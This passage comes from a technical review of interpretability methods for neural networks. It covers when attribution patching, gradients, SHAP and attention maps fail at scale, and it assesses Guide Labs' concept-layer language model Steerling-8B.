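Explanation quality rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the closed models. In Qwen 3, the share of explanations that misled all five predicting models fell from 15.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.4% at 32 billion. The rates for GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 were nearly the same, at 8.4% and 7.7%.

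About nine-tenths of the explanations' predictive value came from things that another capable model could have written without access to the internals of the model being explained. When Mayne and colleagues swapped in an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the score fell only slightly, for example from 34.2% to 31.2% for Qwen 3. The difference was consistent across families, though, so models do seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack.

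### What closed models prevent

The largest model in these attribution studies is Llama 3.1 70B, and none of them includes the closed models that appear in the studies of written explanations. Gradients, attention weights and relevance propagation require access to the network's internals, which the companies that run closed models don't provide. Methods that only remove or replace words can work without that access if the company reports the probability of each token. If it returns only text, researchers have to run every altered prompt many times to estimate how the probabilities changed. Tests of written explanations need only text, so they can include closed models.

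## What in a large network can make an explanation method fail?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an attribution method might work on a small network and fail on a large one. Scores such as comprehensiveness are of little use for testing these explanations, because they also change with a model's confidence and how it combines features. Altering one part of the network and measuring the effect on its output is more informative.

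### Patching one part at a time

Activation patching measures the effect of one internal part. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary", and a second prompt with the names swapped. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the internal values. They then rerun it on the first prompt but replace the output of one part with its saved value from the second. The part might be an attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. If $a$ is the part's value on the first prompt, $a + \delta$ its value on the second and $M$ the output score, the effect is

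$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

The method doesn't require annotated regions. It also avoids grey patches and blank words because both values come from real prompts, although a value from one prompt may still be unusual in the context of the other.

Each part needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron values in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching instead estimates every effect at once, from two forward runs and one backward pass:

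$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

This applies the gradient method to internal values and uses the second prompt as the baseline. Comparing $\hat\Delta$ with $\Delta$ therefore directly tests how well a gradient predicts the effect of a real change.

### Curvature

The estimate is exact if the output changes along a straight line between $a$ and $a + \delta$. Otherwise it omits a second-order term and a smaller remainder:

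$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, which describes how the gradient changes. For $M(a) = a^2$ at $a = 1$, a patch of $\delta = 1$ changes the output by 3, while the gradient predicts 2. With $\delta = 2$, the output changes by 8, while the gradient predicts 4. Doubling the patch quadruples the error from 1 to 4, so large patches are a problem even in a small network.

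Attention is a common cause of failure. A transformer computes attention weights from vectors called queries and keys, and a weight close to 1 hardly responds to small changes in them. Suppose the weight is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ and a patch lowers $s$ from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015. Even with the second-order term, the predicted fall is only 0.059. In Pythia-12B, many of the parts that attribution patching wrongly ranked as unimportant were queries and keys with large changes in attention. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

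They also describe a failure caused by cancellation. Suppose a part of the network raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the 0.95 by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true effect. More layers allow more indirect routes, but that alone doesn't show that near-cancellation becomes more common.

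Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching in five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five attention heads with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute error of their estimated effects, and divided by the range of true effects. One task was the name task above, another asked for a year later than a given one, and a third asked the model to complete a fact. Each cell gives the error before and after correction, in percent.

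| Model | Names | Years | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 18.1 → 3.0 | 44.1 → 23.3 | – |
| Pythia, 410M | 22.3 → 18.0 | 35.7 → 21.5 | 68.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14.8 → 2.9 | – | 41.6 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 16.5 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 0.6 | 51.7 → 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.8 → 3.5 | 19.5 → 6.5 | 53.2 → 48.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | – | – | 60.8 → 56.9 |

The correction computes the second-order term with one extra backward pass. Where the patch is large, it splits the patch into five steps and corrects each one. (The corrected Gemma figure for years uses a single step.)

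Model size accounts for little of the variation in error in this table. On the name task, the error stays between 15% and 22% while the parameter count grows more than sixtyfold. Within Llama 3.1 8B, the error ranges from about 20% to 53% depending on the task. The tasks aren't fully comparable, because the name task swaps two names while the others replace a token with a random one. Gemma 2 is the only family with two sizes on the same task, and its error rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

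Zhang and Wang had predicted a high error for Pythia-410M on the name task because its patches are too large for a local approximation. It did have the highest error of the five models on that task, but only by a few points, and its error on facts was three times as high. It differed from the other models in that a single correction step overshot and raised the error to 47.5%. Pythia-410M is one of the smallest models in the table, so the prediction was about patch size rather than network size.

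The results on facts are harder to explain by curvature. Integrated Gradients, applied along the path from $a$ to $a + \delta$, should recover the true effect exactly if it takes enough steps. With 10 steps, its error was still 63.9% for Pythia-410M on facts. On the name task, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. Perhaps the output jumps somewhere along the path, or the estimate and the measurement differ in some other way. In either case, the second-order term can't be the main error there, although Zhang and Wang describe it as dominant in general.

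The evidence about where the curvature comes from is stronger. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. A part near the input of a deep network has many layers after it, so depth would probably make the estimate worse.

### Larger models from the same family

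Comparisons within model families do show a decline as models grow. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between estimated and true effects on 100 prompts of the name task, for both attribution patching and its own method, relevance patching. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. For example, it treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant in an activation function of the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, so a locally flat slope no longer hides the effect. Each cell gives the result for the smallest model tested in the family, then the largest.

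| Part and method | GPT-2, Small → Large | Pythia, 70M → 410M | Qwen2, 0.5B → 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, attribution patching | 0.753 → 0.740 | 0.728 → 0.695 | 0.684 → 0.230 |
| Residual stream, relevance patching | 0.968 → 0.853 | 0.898 → 0.874 | 0.922 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs, attribution patching | 0.979 → 0.461 | 0.981 → 0.879 | 0.933 → 0.395 |
| Attention outputs, relevance patching | 0.962 → 0.965 | 0.986 → 0.903 | 0.965 → 0.569 |
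| MLP outputs, attribution patching | 0.195 → 0.006 | 0.507 → 0.501 | 0.717 → 0.471 |
| MLP outputs, relevance patching | 0.992 → 0.956 | 0.967 → 0.948 | 0.981 → 0.622 |

The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and the MLPs are the layers that process each token separately. Attribution patching got worse from the smallest to the largest model in each family in all nine comparisons, though by less than 0.04 in three of them. Relevance patching got worse in eight of the nine.

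This is the best evidence here that gradient estimates deteriorate with size, but it covers one task and one model at each size. With attribution patching, GPT-2 Medium did better than GPT-2 Small on MLP outputs (0.551 against 0.195), and Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters did far better than the smaller GPT-2 Large on attention outputs (0.942 against 0.461). Model design evidently matters too. The fall in Qwen2 is also puzzling because it affects both methods, so the relevance rules don't repair whatever changed between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

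Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values in each layer, was one suspected cause of error in attribution patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing the step from GPT-2 Small and fine-tuning the model to work without it, and found that attribution patching did not become more accurate.

Two robot controllers of similar size gave very different results. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both build on a vision-language model with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction, for instance changing "left" to "right", and patched layers of the module that generates the movements. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for GR00T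 N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. In four layers of π0.5, reversing a direction had a strongly negative true effect, but the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive. The two modules receive the instruction in different ways, but the models also differ in other respects, so the study doesn't identify the cause.

Estimates for small parts can remain accurate in much larger models. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimated the effects of single neurons and measured 256 neurons in each tested layer exactly. Most of these had the largest estimates, and the rest were a representative sample. They used the sample's median error to correct the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. The remaining error, as a share of the total effect, was 0.7% to 1.2% for Gemma 2 9B and 0.7% to 1.1% for Qwen3 32B, depending on the task. These figures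 aren't comparable with the errors for attention heads, because they include exact measurements and average over a whole layer. A single neuron is also a much smaller patch than a head, which reduces the curvature error.

### Noisy gradients

A gradient can also change erratically from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, gave networks a single number between −2 and 2 as input and measured the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced points. Neighbouring slopes were similar in a network with one hidden layer but looked like random noise in one with 24 layers. Such a gradient is correct for an infinitely small change in the input but is almost no help in predicting the effect of a visible change.

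They derived the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs for a part with $L$ layers between it and the output:

| Network | Correlation | With 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | about $10^{-15}$ |
| Skip connections | $(3/4)^L$ | about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ | about 0.14 for $\beta = 1$ |

The factor $\beta$ scales what each layer adds to the skip connection, and a small $\beta$ keeps gradients more regular. Each extra layer halves the correlation in a plain network, while going from 50 to 200 layers in the last design halves it only once.

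Nearly all modern networks have skip connections, so the most dramatic row doesn't apply to them. The formulas also describe untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to make gradients more regular. In the formulas, noise depends on depth, not on the number of parameters, so it might contribute to the lower single-deletion scores of deeper ResNets but wouldn't explain why most methods also scored lower on a wider ResNet with the same number of layers.

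Raw gradients perform badly on some large language models. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ranked the input tokens of Llama 3.1 8B and blanked them in order. Their total score, in percentage points, is the average probability of the right answer when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus the average when only those tokens are missing.

| Attribution | Facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
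|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

The gradient did worse than random on two of the three datasets. Noise can't be the whole reason, since multiplying the same gradient by the input raised the score on passages from −3.27 to 29.15. The gradient must have contained useful information that its size alone didn't show. Integrated Gradients averages over many points, which reduces noise but also helps with curvature, so its better scores don't show which problem was larger.

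### Tokens that do another job

Many explanations of transformers assume that a token inside the network still represents the patch or word it started from. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that this assumption fails for some background patches. Certain tokens in areas with little information, such as a plain sky, take on very large values, and the network uses these tokens for internal computation. Attention maps then show bright specks in the background.

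The specks may be faithful in one sense, because the network does use those tokens, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it uses the sky. Methods that read importance from internal tokens and project it back onto the image can lead to this mistake. Occlusion would not lead to it in the same way, because it changes the pixels and measures the output.

Darcet and colleagues added a few empty tokens, called registers, which took over this role and left the maps smooth. Registers also let object-discovery methods work with larger models, which suggests that the specks had been an obstacle to those methods. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later removed the large values without retraining, by editing the neurons that create them. *ViT-5* (2026), a transformer design, includes four registers at every model size.

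It is harder to establish how the problem grows with network size. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and counts a token as an outlier if its magnitude is in the top 2% for that model. This threshold is a reasonable way to find tokens worth studying, but it gives every model the same share of outliers, so we can't use their number to tell whether outliers become more common as models grow.

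Language models have a similar problem, the attention sink, where much of the attention goes to the first token regardless of its meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B the sink appears around the second layer, along with a sharp rise in the first token's magnitude. The sink persists even when the text is random tokens. If the first token takes 80% of the attention, a heatmap scaled to its highest value will make every other token look unimportant.

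Sinks aren't specific to large models. *Surgery* (2026) describes them as ubiquitous in both small and large language models, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that different architectures produce them through different mechanisms. They are fairly easy to work around. When Jantsch and colleagues left special tokens, such as a marker for the start of the text, out of the ranking on facts, last-layer attention scored 19.57, better than Integrated Gradients.

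### Backup parts

Activation patching gives the true effect of changing one part, but that effect may not reflect the part's importance. If two heads can each supply the name "Mary", patching either one alone changes nothing, as in the "or" network. A smooth version is $M = a + b - ab$, with both heads at 1. The gradient is zero for each head, and setting either to 0 leaves $M$ at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers $M$ to 0. The whole drop comes from the interaction created by the $-ab$ term, which has an effect only when both heads change.

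Attribution patching can therefore give exactly the same results as activation patching while both miss the evidence. Testing pairs of heads would reveal backups of this kind, but Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which make 523,776 pairs. Even testing every pair would fail if three heads held the same information.

Later parts of a language model also sometimes partly make up for a change to an earlier part, which researchers call self-repair. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that self-repair may be why corrupting the instruction had effects of the opposite sign in the last layers of their robot models, but they didn't test this.

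The deeper ResNets' smaller losses when one patch was missing are consistent with larger networks having more room for backups. Removing groups of parts would be a more direct test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this in Pythia-70M for the task of matching a verb to its subject. About 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, and removing only a few of them drastically reduced that performance. This small model apparently had little backup for those features. Repeating the experiment across a model family would show whether this changes with size.

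### Too many parts to test

Cost has the clearest link to size. Exact Shapley values take about a million runs of the model for 20 words and $10^{30}$ for 100. Researchers therefore usually average over $m$ random orders of the features instead of all of them. If a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across orders, the standard error of its average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

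In the toy model with a product term, $x_1$ contributes 0.2 in half the orders and 0.8 in the other half, so $\sigma = 0.3$. Averaging over 100 orders gives an error of 0.03, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 900 orders. Each order needs one run per feature, so 900 orders for a 1,000-word text would take 900,000 runs. The number of runs no longer grows exponentially with the number of features, but measuring small differences between words still takes many runs.

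Activation patching takes less computation, at one run per part, but it still becomes slow on long inputs. Jantsch and colleagues report that it took 15 seconds for a set of short factual sentences on Llama 3.1 8B and about 90 minutes for passages with questions. Their method, which works backwards from the answer in a single pass, took 5 seconds and about 2 minutes. On the name task, its scores for the 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was close to arbitrary.

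Reusing measurements from earlier prompts also saves time, but the results are more variable. Zhang and colleagues used it to correct average effects across a dataset. This reduced the error on facts by 75% to 79% for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but raised the error on the name task by 52% for one of them.

High computing demands also distort comparisons between model sizes. Zhang and Wang estimate that Integrated Gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, so they ran it only on smaller ones. In the study of single neurons, the name task had 100 evaluation prompts for Gemma 2 9B and 10 for Qwen3 32B. If researchers use faster methods or fewer examples for large models, a drop in explanation quality may come from those changes rather than from model size.

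### SHAP on internal features

Some researchers apply attribution methods to sparse-autoencoder features instead of single neurons. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP finds the features that matter. They took 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small and trained two small classifiers, called probes, on them to predict whether a film review is positive. SHAP then assigned each feature a share of the probe's output.

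To measure real effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and these effects for 116 features. Importance ignores the sign of the effect, while direction includes it. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

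| Probe and attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, its own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small neural network, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small neural network, gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP indicated only slightly which features matter, and did not indicate whether they make the model more positive or more negative. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much better than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

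SHAP probably failed to predict direction because its values were averaged across reviews. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value on one review is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average activation. When these values are averaged over 2,000 similar reviews, the positive and negative differences almost cancel, and the sign of what remains is largely chance. The weight keeps its sign, which would explain why it predicted direction much better. When the researchers compared SHAP values for individual reviews with effects on the same reviews, the correlation for direction among active features was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged values.

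Another problem is that SHAP explained the probe, while the experiment measured effects on GPT-2. The probe learned to predict the reviewers' opinions, and GPT-2 may not use the same features to choose between two adjectives. The SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so approximation error can't account for the low correlations. An accurate explanation of a probe can therefore be a poor explanation of the underlying model. The experiment used only one small model, so it doesn't show whether the problem gets worse with size.

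## Can a model be trained so that its explanations can be checked?

An ordinary language model learns to predict text. This training doesn't teach it what a missing word looks like or make its internal values match ideas people can name. Some researchers therefore blame much of the trouble with post-hoc explanations on the training rather than the explanation methods. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse engineering finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. Julius Adebayo led the work on scrambled networks and planted shortcuts, and now runs Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be explained. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company announced its model of that name, which has 8 billion parameters.

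### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on that model, sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Both refer to a chosen set of changes, such as replacing a word with a mask token.

The first condition, agreement, requires the attribution to predict the effect of each change before anyone makes it. If $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change in an output score and $\hat\Delta\ell$ the predicted one, then for some tolerance $\xi$

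$$|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$$

The second condition, validity, requires that the model met changes of this kind in training.

Gradients fail on agreement when the change is large, as in the one-variable network whose output is flat at $x = 2$. Removal tests that use replacements the model has never seen fail on validity.

Training can fix the second failure more easily than the first. In the toy model with the product term, occlusion correctly predicts the effect of removing $x_1$ but not of removing all four features, and Integrated Gradients does the reverse. Training the model on many inputs with missing features would make every removal valid, but this mismatch would remain. Agreement therefore depends on the explanation method and on which changes are in the set, however the model was trained.

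### Fine-tuning with missing words

Researchers were already training models for validity in 2021, when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned models to handle a fixed number of masked tokens and Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea to models that predict the next token. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extended the approach to any number of masked tokens, using RoBERTa, which learns by filling in masked words. Masked language models usually train with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, but a removal test masks up to 100%. Fine-tuning on a new task can also make the model forget what the mask token means. So during fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues left half of each batch intact and masked the other half at random, drawing a new rate between 0 and 100% for each text. Unlike remove-and-retrain, this produces a single model that people can both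 use and test.

An explanation doesn't mask words at random, so they also tested whether texts masked according to an explanation produced internal values in the model from the same distribution as randomly masked validation texts. They acknowledge that this test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can never prove that inputs are familiar.

To score an attribution, they masked the top-ranked tokens (for example, the top 10%), recomputed the attribution on the remaining tokens, and repeated this until none were left. They recomputed it because a token can become important once its substitute is masked. The attribution counts as faithful if the model performs worse than it would with random tokens masked.

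Madsen and colleagues compared nine attribution measures on 16 classification datasets. Methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones, although the training also improved some gradient-based methods. The methods still differed on models that had learned to handle missing words, which is good evidence that training alone is not to blame for unfaithful explanations. They call these models "faithfulness measurable", a more modest claim than "explainable", because anyone can test how good a proposed explanation is with little computation, even though a given prediction may have no good explanation.

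### A layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so from the start of its training it learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, between 5% and 95%, has been masked. It writes by starting from a block of 64 masks and filling them in. When the team later trained it to follow instructions, they masked the user's messages as well as the answers, so that prompts with gaps would still resemble its training data.

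*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline, to attribute an output to the words of a prompt. It describes the path from mask to word as made of states the model was trained on. That seems wrong, because the model was trained on masks and words but never on the vectors between them, where Integrated Gradients takes its gradients. Masking each word and measuring how the output changes would avoid this problem, and Madsen's earlier results favour that approach. None of the paper's four interpretability measures compares the attributions with the effect of masking words, so the agreement condition remains untested for input attributions.

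The second part of the design concerns ideas instead of words. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the team clustered the tags into a library of 33,732 named concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus with them. Between the transformer and its output, the team inserted a layer that splits the transformer's final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

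Here $K_i$ is the vector of named concept $i$ and $k_i$ its activity, between 0 and 1. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model forms by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score of an output token $y$ is the product of $h$ with a vector $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way. An invented example for the token "goal":

| Part | Activity | Effect at full activity | Contribution |
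|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept "football" | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Named concept "contract law" | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.4 |
| Score | | | 3.5 |

Switching off only "football" in this layer lowers the score by exactly 1.8. For edits of this kind, the change the explanation predicts matches the actual change exactly.

The sum is exact only because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts miss. Any set of vectors, including random ones, would also give an exact sum. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) diagrams the last steps as removing the concept information and then adding it back, so in normal use the model's output is the same as it would be without the concept layer. The concepts get their role from training, when the program randomly drops some of the remainder so that the model has to predict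 partly from the concepts.

### Do the measures improve with scale?

The team trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They used four measures of interpretability:

- Concept loss is the error in detecting which named concepts a passage contains.
- Independence loss is the covariance between the named and unnamed parts.
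- Concept contribution is the share of the output score that comes from concepts, named or unnamed, and not from the remainder.
- Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept favours fit its name.

All four improved with compute for both kinds of model. The team then used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's results, once from total compute and once from parameters and training tokens separately.

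| Measure | Better | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the target budgets for the small models with concepts span only a factor of about 30, from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. The prediction of its ordinary language-modelling loss was still good, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72.

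The interpretability results are more mixed. Steerling-8B's independence loss was better than the prediction from compute, as the team emphasises, but much worse than the prediction from the other fit, which explained more of the variation among the small models. The loss rose to 2.863 after instruction training. It is also hard to compare across model sizes because it uses a covariance, which depends on the length of the vectors. Halving the vectors for both parts would cut the loss to a sixteenth without separating the parts any better.

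Concept loss is close to zero largely because nearly every concept is absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about 8 concepts per passage in a held-out test. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, $p = 8/33{,}732$, would have a loss of

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \approx 0.0022$$

A reported value of 0.002 is thus weak evidence that the model detects the concepts at all, and its accurate prediction means little.

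Alignment had mostly levelled off before the model got large. A 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained on a small fraction of the data, already reached about 3.7. The best evidence of improvement at scale is concept contribution, which rose from about 0.80 in that model to 0.876 in Steerling-8B, though the two models' training settings differed somewhat.

### The cost in performance

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times more compute, averaged 57.8%. The claim that it comes within about 10% of its peers is based on this comparison. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but trailed the best of the six, OLMo 2 7B, by almost 16 points. The gap widened after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks and five peers averaged 45.4%.

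These models differ in data and design as well as compute, so the gap doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. The small models give a better comparison, because the team trained matching pairs with and without the layer on the same data. They report a small, fixed difference in how loss improves with compute, and no sign that the disadvantage grows. But the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. The team thinks this handicaps the smallest models with concepts and makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

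### Objections

Guide Labs chose the measures and has a commercial interest in these results, since it serves the model through a product called Clarity. Training directly targets three of the four measures, so their improvement shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the explanations are more accurate. The fourth, alignment, is judged by the same language model that named the concepts.

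To address the worry about names, the team ran a blind study. Raters saw words typical of the passages labelled with a concept and scored how well several names fitted them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for decoys. These ratings are decent support for the names, although they covered only 34 concepts. The study did not test what the model's own vectors encode.

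A vector may encode more than the concept it is named after. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the score would be numerically correct, but a reader would still misunderstand it. To limit this, the team replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during part of the training. A comment on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects more broadly that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The exact sum doesn't rule this out, because the remainder makes the sum exact whatever the concepts are.

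Much of the output may also come from parts without names. In the "goal" example, concept contribution would be $(1.6 + 1.5)/3.5 = 0.89$, but the named concepts account for only 0.46. The measure can also be high despite a large remainder if the other parts cancel. If the named concepts contribute 10, the unnamed ones −9 and the remainder 1, the remainder is half of the total score of 2, but concept contribution is $19/20 = 0.95$. Guide Labs calls the remainder a "small correction term" on its software page. But when the team tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving the remainder out lowered accuracy on one benchmark from about 0.36 to 0.31, so they kept it.

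Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports identifying thousands of new concepts among the unnamed ones after training, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode. This makes more of the sum readable, but it is post-hoc interpretation, so the names may be wrong.

The sum doesn't explain what happens in the 32 transformer layers below the concept layer. It can show that "football" added 1.8 to the score, but not why the model treated football as relevant. The team accepts this limit and claims only to answer specified questions about an output, not to make the whole model transparent.

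Experiments on those lower layers give the most direct support for the view that training matters. The team added a concept's vector to the model's internal values in these layers, which should make the model write about that concept. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team added them. The team attributed this to the lack of such additions in training. They then compared two short training runs, only one of which included phases with these additions. A language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality, and the combined score was 1.189 with the phases and 1.088 without. The gain is modest and came mostly from better text quality. The final model scored 1.148, compared with 1.156 for the pretrained version when the concept was described in the prompt.

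These methods don't make a model easier to explain if it was trained without them. Most language models in use predict the next token and have no trained mask token. Madsen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning with masks could work for any language model with enough capacity, and the Guide Labs team expects its approach to work with fine-tuning too, but with weaker guarantees. An organisation that controls its model could fine-tune it this way and deploy the result, so the model it tests would be the one people use. An outside auditor who can't retrain the model has to rely on post-hoc methods.
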